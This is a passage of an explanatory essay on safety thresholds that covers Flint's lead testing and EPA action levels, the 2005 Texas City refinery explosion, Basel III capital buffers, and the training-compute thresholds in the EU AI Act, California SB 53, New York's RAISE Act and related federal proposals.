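Officials continued to say that the water was fine. Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, and a group of residents handed out 300 test kits and got 271 back. Of these, 45 samples were above 15 ppb, the 90th percentile was 26.8 ppb and the highest reading was 158 ppb. Worried residents had volunteered for the test, which may have raised the figures, but the team also could not target the homes with lead pipes. In October 2015 Flint returned to its old supply from Lake Huron. By the first half of 2026 its 90th percentile had fallen to 3 ppb, according to the State of Michigan's *Whitmer Mayor Sheldon Mark Milestone Completed Lead Service Line Replacement in Flint* (2026).

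The deletions made things worse, but the officials' reasoning would have been wrong even if the city had honestly measured 12 ppb. They misunderstood what crossing the limit shows, which is one of the five classing questions. A result above 15 ppb suggests that corrosion control is inadequate. A result below it suggests that the system is doing about as well as a typical treated one, but Flint had no corrosion control. This misreading is common. SAS analyzed the statistics carefully but still described water above 15 ppb as unsafe, which implies that water below it is safe.

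Two changes to the design would have helped. The state could have been required to decide which samples were valid before anyone saw the results, so that it could not choose among them afterwards. Each high reading could also have required action at that address, so that the residents' safety did not depend on the town's percentile. The 2024 rule partly adopts the second change, since a supplier must investigate any site above 10 ppb even when the supplier's 90th percentile is acceptable.

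### The trigger level and the new 10 ppb

In 2021 EPA added a *trigger level* of 10 ppb, below the action level of 15 ppb. A supplier between the two would have had to start planning or studying treatment. This was a sensible use of an inner limit, but EPA dropped it in 2024 because two levels made the rule more complex and were hard to explain to the public. Suppliers never had to act on the trigger level, because EPA kept most of the older rule in force when the 2021 rule was about to take effect (EPA, *2021 LCRR Requirements that Are Retained in the Final Lead and Copper*, 2024).

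The 2024 rule will lower the action level from 15 to 10 ppb on 1 November 2027. Suppliers must already notify the public within 24 hours of learning that they have exceeded the current level. Michigan has had its own level of 12 ppb since 2025.

EPA chose the 10 in the same way as the 15, but with much better data. It took the highest 90th percentile that each of 6,551 systems had reported from 2012 to 2020 and adjusted it for stricter sampling. These are the shares of systems with corrosion control that would meet each candidate level:

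| Systems with corrosion control | 15 ppb or less | 10 ppb or less | 5 ppb or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead service lines | 95% | 92% | 82% |
| Lead service lines | 73% | 60% | 38% |

EPA rejected 5 ppb because most treated systems with lead pipes could not meet it, and because the many studies this would trigger would take staff away from replacing those pipes. The new number is therefore no better a guide to health risk than the old one was. A different part of the 2024 rule does more to correct the mistake. Suppliers must replace nearly all lead service lines within about ten years, whatever their test results, so the most important protection no longer depends on a threshold.

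The American Water Works Association, which represents water utilities, has challenged the rule that sets that requirement, and a federal appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026. The Trump administration is defending the rule, which dates from the Biden administration (NRDC, *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule Challenged by*, 2026). Kutzing and McProud's *Challenges to the LCRI* reports that the judges asked almost entirely about whether a utility "controls" a pipe on private property merely because it has access to it. The judges had not ruled by early December, and Kutzing and McProud expect a decision around spring 2027. The rule remains in effect in the meantime.

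### The tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot tower that boils petrol ingredients to separate the lighter ones from the heavier. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, reconstructed this one in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

The tower was supposed to hold a shallow pool of liquid at the bottom, with vapour above. Its gauge measured the liquid level only between about 4 and 9 feet above the base, and displayed it as a percentage of that 5-foot span.

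| Gauge reading | Height of liquid | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 feet | Level required by the start-up procedure |
| 72% | 7.6 feet | First high-level alarm, which sounded |
| 78% | 7.9 feet | Second, separate alarm, which failed |
| 100% | 9 feet | Top of the gauge's range |

During the night, operators filled the tower until the gauge read 99%. The real level was already around 13 feet. In the morning, the day shift restarted the flow into the tower and lit the furnace that heated the liquid, but left the outlet valve closed, so the tower kept filling for more than three hours.

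The gauge then gave falsely reassuring readings. It measured the buoyant force on a submerged float, so once liquid covered the float completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth. Heating made the liquid less dense, and the reading fell to just under 80% while the real level rose to about 158 feet. The error would have been obvious if the control screen had shown the flows in and out side by side.

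Shortly after one o'clock, liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside of the tower to three safety valves. The weight of this column, nearly 150 feet high, raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 to about 64 psi. The valves opened at around 40 psi, as designed, and sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, and petrol ingredients erupted from the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary office trailers that the company had placed close to the drum.

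### A limit that nobody enforced

The operators who filled the tower past 50% were following custom. In most start-ups over the previous five years, the level had gone well above what the procedure allowed, often beyond the range of the gauge. Operators kept it high because the furnace could lose its flow of liquid and be damaged if the level fell too low. Too much liquid had never caused a disaster, so a high level seemed the safer error. Managers did not investigate these start-ups as near misses or rewrite the procedure, and by 2005 operators were in effect treating the 50% limit as optional.

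At Texas City, the operators misclassified the tower's 50% mark by misjudging what had to happen once the level passed it. The written procedure required them to bring the level back down, but in practice they did nothing, even with an alarm sounding. The mark was only an operational limit, and passing it briefly was not dangerous, but the tower had no enforced critical limit beyond it. No device stopped the flow when the tower was too full, whereas a reactor trips automatically well before its safety limit.

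An automatic shut-off triggered by a separate level sensor would probably have prevented the explosion. It would also have needed a workable start-up procedure, because operators who regularly run above a shut-off point have a reason to bypass it. That procedure could have set a lower limit to protect the furnace and an upper limit to protect the tower, with a stated response to each. A gauge that covered the tower's full height would have helped too, as would a rule to treat the level as unknown whenever a gauge reads at the top of its range.

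### Why the injury rate was reassuring

The refinery's recordable injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history, although workers had died in accidents there that year. US employers calculate the rate as follows:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours in a year, so a rate of 1 means about one injury per hundred workers a year. Most recordable injuries are falls, cuts and strains, and their causes have little to do with what makes a tower overfill.

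Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers and 20 injuries in a typical year, a rate of 1 per 100 workers. Its equipment then deteriorates, raising the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. In 49 years out of 50, the injury rate will still be about 1. If the company also runs a successful campaign against slips, the rate will fall even as the refinery becomes more dangerous. At Texas City, bonuses depended partly on the injury rate but not on any measure of explosion risk. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that reliance on injury rates had hidden the state of the refinery's process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases).

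The Board recommended that the industry develop indicators of process safety. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published them as Recommended Practice 754, which sorts events into four tiers:

| Tier | What companies count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A leak that causes a death or a costly fire |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak above a set quantity |
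| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | A level beyond its safe operating limit; a relief valve that opens |
| 4 | Weak discipline or management | Overdue inspections; incomplete training |

Tiers 1 and 2 record harm or near-harm that has already happened. Tier 3 would have been the useful one at Texas City, because it would have counted every overfilled start-up, beginning years before anyone died. The standard calls for companies to publish only the first two tiers and leaves the others mainly for each site's own use. This is defensible, because sites define their safe operating limits differently and public comparison would tempt them to define the limits loosely. But it also means that outsiders mostly see the evidence that is rarest and arrives latest.

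### Capital that banks are meant to use

Operators at Texas City took a limit too lightly, but banks can take their capital limits too seriously. Capital is funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses. If a bank lends $100 and has $8 of capital, it can lose $8 before its depositors and other creditors are at risk.

International rules known as Basel III express capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. For the best-quality capital, the minimum is 4.5%. A bank that falls below it may have to raise money at once, and may lose its licence or face closure. Above the minimum is a *capital conservation buffer* of another 2.5 percentage points, so a bank outside the buffer has at least 7%. (Large banks have further buffers, and national regulators can add more.)

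A bank may operate inside the buffer, but it must keep a share of its earnings instead of paying them out as dividends, share buybacks or discretionary bonuses. The share rises as capital falls:

| Capital ratio | Earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | No required share |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | 40% |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 60% |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

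The minimum is therefore close to a critical limit, and the top of the buffer is an operational limit with a graduated response.

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $100 billion and capital of $8 billion, and then loses $1.5 billion in a recession. Its capital ratio falls to about 6.5%. It can carry on lending, keep 40% of its earnings and rebuild slowly. But if it treats 7% as a floor, it must raise new capital or cut its assets to about $93 billion. To restore its original 8% ratio by shrinking, it would have to cut them to about $81 billion. Cutting loans this much makes sense for one bank, but if many banks do it together, they deepen the recession that caused the losses.

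### What banks did in 2020

In March 2020, as the pandemic began, the European Central Bank said that banks could operate below the level of the conservation buffer. US regulators also encouraged banks to use their buffers, and changed how they calculated earnings so that limits on payouts would tighten gradually instead of abruptly.

Very few banks used their capital buffers, but that by itself proves little because most did not need to. Governments supported households and firms, loan losses were smaller than expected, and several regulators restricted dividends across the industry. Average capital ratios rose during the year.

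Comparisons between banks give better evidence. In *Caution: do not cross!* (2022), Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues used European credit records to separate banks' willingness to lend from firms' demand for loans. Banks with little room above their buffers reduced lending relative to other banks, even after the researchers allowed for government support. Some firms that relied on those banks could not replace the credit elsewhere, and they cut jobs.

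Berrospide, Gupta and Seay found a similar pattern in the United States, in *Un-used Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs during the Pandemic* (2021). Banks that began the pandemic close to their buffers cut loan commitments to small and medium-sized firms by about 1.4% more per quarter, and were about 4% more likely to end a lending relationship, than banks with more room.

Neither study can completely rule out that banks near their buffers were weaker or more cautious in other ways. But the two used different data and reached the same conclusion, so many banks probably treated the top of the buffer as a minimum.

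These banks overestimated what the rules require after a bank crosses the line, or feared what would happen in practice. The rules require only smaller payouts, but investors may read a cut dividend as a sign of trouble, and a bank cannot be sure how quickly its regulator will want the buffer rebuilt. A bank that avoids using the buffer because it expects its share price to fall and its borrowing costs to rise has not misunderstood the rules. In that case the fault lies mainly in the design, which makes a bank that uses its buffer look, publicly and alone, as if it is failing.

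Regulators can avoid this problem by lowering the requirement. Basel III includes a *countercyclical buffer*, which national authorities raise in good times and can cut to zero in bad ones. The Bank of England cut its rate from 1% to zero in March 2020. A bank at 7.5% with a requirement of 8% is inside its buffer. If the regulator cuts the requirement to 7%, the same bank is half a percentage point above it. The cut applies to every bank at once, so none stands out.

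Regulators can release a buffer only if it is already above zero. At the start of 2020, most countries' countercyclical buffers were at or near zero. In 2022 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, supported countries that choose to keep a positive rate when risks are neither high nor low, and the UK uses 2% for such periods. Releasing a buffer also works only if regulators cut it early enough and say how long the cut will last, since a bank that expects the old requirement to return within months will be reluctant to use the freed capital for lending.

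## What do compute thresholds in AI law require when they are crossed?

Three laws use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A US executive order did the same until January 2025. A developer that crosses the threshold in any of them must give notice, run tests, publish information or report incidents, but none of them requires it to stop training or withhold the model.

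| Law | Line (operations) | Other test | First duty after crossing | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | None | Notice within two weeks | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Publication | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publication | New office in the state's financial regulator |
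| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Above 10^26 | None | Report on training plans and tests | US Department of Commerce |

### Counting the operations

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, is more like the car's speed.

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training it processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and a training program adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. The usual estimate of the compute is:

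training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which is above the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one.

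The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their developers would count only those.

Developers can also work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

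Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. If the developer in the example ran 10,000 chips for 28 days, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, this formula also gives 1.2 × 10^25. If utilisation was actually 40%, the total is 9.6 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. An honest mistake about one input could therefore change whether a developer close to a threshold appears to have crossed it.

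The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, if a developer reports 9.6 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 12.5 × 10^24. This tolerance is loose compared with that of a reactor's pressure trip, but the thresholds are ten times apart, and few models will fall within 30% of one.

### What goes into the total

Early estimates of training compute mostly covered one long training run. Developers now do a lot of further training after that run, and often use one model to write training text for another, so the estimate depends on which of these stages they count.

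The European total is cumulative. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities:

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Later fine-tuning | Research that only teaches the staff something |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Generating training data that is publicly available |
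| Training any earlier models whose parameters went into this one | Training a larger model that this one learned to imitate |

If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten.

The last exclusion could matter a great deal. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. If it spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the large model and 3 × 10^24 on the small one, the small model stays well below the European line, although it owes much of its ability to the larger sum. (The developer would still have to count the cost of using the large model to generate private training data.)

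According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), California's definition also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a score. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching from one to the other. California's law, SB 53, doesn't have the Commission's detailed list of what to include, which leaves more to the developer's judgement. New York uses the same threshold.

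### Above 10^25 in Europe

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish for each new model, so any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to qualify.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will do so. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. The notice may therefore arrive months before there is a model to test. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

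A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting compute. Suppose the main run takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer later uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The model crosses the threshold during reinforcement learning, and the two weeks start when the developer can foresee this.

The developer of a model above the threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks. These duties last for as long as the model is in development or use. They have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

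### Rebuttal and designation

The developer may argue in its notice that the model does not belong in the class. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

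The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe. This seems right, because the classification is meant to determine who must have safeguards and keep checking them. An exemption for good safeguards would remove the duty to maintain them.

Arguments about capability are more likely to succeed, and they should get easier to win. The class consists of models that match the most advanced ones, and the Commission says that this level will rise over time, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same unless it is changed. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP was among the largest in the world in 2023, but its developer could now point to many stronger ones. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold.

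The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore doesn't trigger the automatic notice, but the duties may still apply.

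### The guidelines' two other numbers

The Act's basic rules cover all general-purpose models, including those far below 10^25 FLOP, but the Act does not set a compute threshold for counting as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP. A model above this normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or if it can generate images or video from a written description.

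The developer must document how it built and tested the model, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

The 10^23 FLOP figure is only indicative. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count as general-purpose because it does only one narrow job. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP counts if it is unusually versatile.

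The second number applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company takes on the duties when its modification uses more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find or estimate the original's training compute, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

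The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. By the formula above, training on another trillion tokens takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times the parameters. A fixed number would have affected people who modify large models far more than people who modify small ones.

If the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large, so in practice the rule exempts most companies that adapt an existing model.

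### Who checks the European figures

Developers do the measuring, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safety measures, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines. A fine can reach €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine.

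These powers let officials check a model's training compute fairly well. They can calculate it from the number of parameters and training tokens, and separately from chip records. Outsiders without these powers usually have neither source, because many developers no longer publish this information. Testing the finished model does not reveal its training compute, but it does give direct evidence of the capabilities for which compute is a proxy.

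The Act's closest measure to a halt is withdrawing a model from the market. This depends on what the Commission finds out about the model and its developer, not on the number of operations. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify.

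The EU amended the Act in 2026 without changing the compute threshold. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026) explains that the amendment postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Rijo's account, also from October 2026, still gives 10^25 as the threshold for systemic risk.

### California and New York

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train such models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Smaller companies above the compute threshold have fewer duties, mainly reporting incidents and publishing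 a document with each new frontier model.

California does not require developers to give notice when they cross the compute threshold. The first public sign of a new model may be the document that accompanies its release, whereas the European notice can come before the main training run. This difference matters most for models that a company trains and uses only internally, though California does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use.

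In California too, the developer measures its own compute, and the law does not provide for routine audits of the figure. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection, so one of them might also reveal a false figure.

New York's legislature passed a different bill, then amended it to be much closer to California's. The amended version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, has the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue test, according to Rijo. Large developers will have to publish their safety measures and report incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days.

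Because of the revenue test, developers of identical models can have different legal duties. A company with $5 billion in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations has all of California's duties. A new company with $100 million in revenue and the same model does not have to publish a risk framework. The exemption protects small businesses from the cost of compliance, but their models can be just as capable as those of larger companies.

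### No federal threshold

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which Pistillo and colleagues describe as the first working example of a compute threshold. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

California's legislature had meanwhile tried to impose stronger duties at the same threshold. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

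Congress had not passed a replacement by early December 2026, though its members had produced several drafts:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) includes a safety group's objection that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
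- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
- On 19 November, three House members published an outline of their own, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced.

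The first two also matter for the state thresholds. If Congress overrides state law without setting its own compute threshold, the United States could end up with none.

### How legislators arrived at the numbers

Officials like compute partly because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training. It is also expensive, so a high line leaves out universities and most small companies. These are reasons for measuring compute, but they do not determine where the line should be. (Whether compute predicts danger is a separate question.)

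The Commission based its 10^23 FLOP figure on estimates of the compute behind eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters. It chose that size because a passage in the Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data, should count as general-purpose. Size and compute were only loosely related. The lowest total was 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and the highest was almost nine times that, 6.5 × 10^23, for a model with a billion.

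The Commission raised the figure from a lower one in an earlier draft after deciding that some of its example models, which academics and non-profit groups had trained for research, were not typical of those the Act should cover. The final number is a judgement about which developers to include, based on a small sample of their models.

The 10^25 threshold reflects the state of the technology in 2023, when EU legislators were negotiating these rules. The research group Epoch AI counts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first publicly known model at or above that level. A threshold there covered the most advanced model of the day and almost no others. By June 2025, Epoch had counted 33 such models from 12 developers.

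The American threshold was higher than the training compute of any model known in October 2023, so it applied only to later models. The executive order presented 10^26 as a temporary figure, to be used until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. The department had not replaced it when the order was revoked. By then California's legislators had already adopted the number, and they later used it again in SB 53.

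These numbers came from looking at existing models and deciding how many of the largest to cover, not from experiments like those behind pasteurisation. Such thresholds go out of date as developers buy more chips, so the Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure or add other measures, such as benchmarks, without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Dozens more models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

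### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

In June, while people in Europe were asking whether 10^25 FLOP was too low a threshold, Anthropic (2026), one of the leading US developers, proposed using it in federal law. Its framework would cover a company that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

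These companies would test their models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report with each significantly more capable model, and an overall risk report every six months. They would report critical incidents within 15 days and pay for regular reviews by an independent evaluator.

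Anthropic also sets out ways for a government agency to block unsafe models. Under one option, the agency could forbid new releases if a company had skipped a required evaluation, or if an evaluation showed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Compute would determine only which companies the agency supervised.

Invented companies illustrate the effect of the financial tests. In the European column, each is assumed to offer its model in the EU.

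| Company | Largest model (FLOP) | AI revenue | AI research spending | EU duties above 10^25 | California | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $300 million | Yes | No | No |
| Established firm | 6 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Well-funded new laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $1.5 billion | Yes | Shorter list | Yes |
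| Market leader | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | $4 billion | Yes | Full list | Yes |

The proposal would most affect the established firm, which is large but stays below California's compute threshold, and the new laboratory, which spends heavily before it earns much.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a 10^25 FLOP threshold would impose costs on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarises his argument. The threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, so it would cover developers of much less capable systems. Large companies can more easily afford the fixed costs of compliance, which would give them an advantage.

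Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A hypothetical $5 million independent review would cost 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $5 billion. Anthropic is also one of the companies that could best afford the rules it recommends. The factor of 100 is less certain, because developers rarely publish their training compute. If the leading models used 10^26 FLOP, the gap would be only a factor of ten.

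However, the objection mostly does not apply to the proposal that Anthropic published in June. The start-up in the table is above the 10^25 compute threshold but would have no duties, because it meets neither financial test. Sacks's argument would be much stronger against a bill that used only a compute threshold.

Sacks made a more careful version of the argument in October, about a draft bill written by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That could happen if more companies meet both of its tests over time. As training gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^25, and in a fast-growing industry more of them will also reach $500 million in revenue. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least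 once a year, which would allow the agency to raise the threshold. The European Commission already has that power but had not used it by October 2026.

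## Which kind of limit is a compute threshold?

Some numbers in safety law are *rules of scope*, which determine who or what a set of duties covers rather than limiting a process. The 1991 lead rule, for example, had stricter requirements for water suppliers serving more than 50,000 people. That number determined which suppliers had to do more and did not measure the lead in their water.

The compute thresholds in AI law mostly set the law's scope. The European one is also partly an indicator threshold, because legislators chose compute as a sign of what a model can do, and officials can disregard it when they have better evidence. None of the thresholds in force is a critical limit or an operational limit.

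### Five questions about 10^25 and 10^26

When a chlorine residual falls below 0.5 mg/L, the operator learns that something has gone wrong. Passing 10^25 operations doesn't alert a developer to a problem in this way, because the developer planned the training run and reserved the chips months earlier. Under the AI Act, crossing that threshold creates a presumption that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones. California's law defines a model above 10^26 operations as a frontier model, with no presumption about its capabilities.

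After crossing a compute threshold, a developer mainly has to give notice, test the model and publish information. A dairy that breaches a critical limit must set aside what it has already produced, but no law requires this of an AI developer. The European duties to reduce systemic risks and protect the model from theft go beyond an inquiry, but they apply to a model that stays in use.

European rules give developers two weeks to report that a model has crossed the compute threshold, whereas an American reactor that exceeds its pressure limit must be shut down within an hour. Two weeks is a reasonable time to register a change of legal status but far too long to respond to a loss of control.

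A developer that crosses the threshold notifies the Commission but does not have to stop work, so it needs no authorisation to resume. It needs the Commission's agreement only if it wants to leave the class by rebutting the presumption.

Officials chose the compute thresholds by looking at existing models. They did not base them on the hazard or on the normal variation of training runs, but they did consider the burden of false alarms, because they wanted to spare universities and small companies.

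### A total that never falls

In other fields, most readings can return to within their limits. An operator can raise the chlorine dose to restore the residual, and a bank can rebuild its capital by keeping its earnings. Training compute is a running total, so once a model has used 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the developer cannot bring the total back below 10^25.

A developer therefore cannot take corrective action in the usual sense, because nothing can bring the count back under the threshold. Repeating the measurement does not help much either. A waterworks that doubts a turbidity alarm can take another sample, and a developer can recount its operations to catch a mistake, but a correct count stays the same however harmless the model turns out to be. Evidence that the alarm was false has to come from a different measurement, such as a capability test.

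A compute threshold also cannot warn of later changes in a model that has already crossed it. If users connect a two-year-old model to new tools and it becomes much better at breaking into computers, the threshold gives no second signal.

A limit can be critical even if the quantity it measures can never fall. For example, airlines must retire certain engine parts after a fixed number of flights. But a developer can keep using a model after its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

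### Testing the four answers

A compute threshold resembles a critical limit in some ways. It is a single number known in advance, and a developer can work out before training whether it will cross it, so a regulator could order a stop in time. But no law requires developers to stop at the threshold. A critical limit must also give assurance that anything within it is safe. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, lists two conditions for an effective training threshold: dangerous models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and models trainable below the threshold must remain non-dangerous. Nobody has validated a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP against the second condition.

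Some proposals for international agreements would ban training outright above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and separates "strict" thresholds, above which training is banned, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the proposals give a strict threshold for total training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. These thresholds would have the form of a critical limit, but the thousandfold range suggests that nobody has yet derived the value from the hazard.

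An operational limit keeps a margin before a critical limit, and crossing it prompts an adjustment that moves the process back towards its target. Compute thresholds meet neither condition. A developer reaches Europe's 10^25 before America's 10^26, much as a waterworks reaches its operational limit of 0.7 mg/L before its critical limit of 0.5 mg/L, but the resemblance is accidental because the two compute thresholds belong to different legal systems. Crossing 10^25 also doesn't usually lead to a corrective adjustment, since the developer usually intends to keep going.

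The thresholds fit better as indicators, because training compute tends to rise before dangerous abilities appear, crossing the line does not show that a model is dangerous, and the main response is to look more closely. But an inquiry normally ends when it finds nothing wrong, and California's law has no equivalent of the European rebuttal, so a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations still counts as a frontier model. The American revenue tests do not fit either, since revenue is not evidence of what a model can do.

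Treating a compute threshold as a rule of scope, which settles who is covered, explains the revenue tests, the permanence, the relaxed deadlines and the origin of the numbers. It fits Europe less well, because the Commission can remove a model above 10^25 FLOP from the systemic-risk class, or add one below that threshold, based on the model's abilities. Under European law, coverage depends on membership of that class, and compute is an indicator that a model belongs in it.

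### The argument for an initial filter

Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford set out a detailed case for using compute in roughly this way. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should treat it as an *initial filter*, which picks out models for oversight and testing and leaves the choice of safeguards to the results of those tests. They give six reasons why compute suits the job:

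| Criterion | Why compute meets it, in their view |
|---|---|
| It tracks risk | More compute tends to make models more capable, and more capable models can do more harm |
| It is easy to measure | A developer can calculate it cheaply from the model's design or its hardware records |
| It is hard to evade | With the same methods, using less compute produces a weaker model |
| It is known early | A developer can estimate it before training |
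| Outsiders can check it | Companies that rent out chips can confirm usage without seeing the model |
| It tracks cost | The duties fall on developers that can afford them |

A 2024 estimate put the cost of the chips for a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

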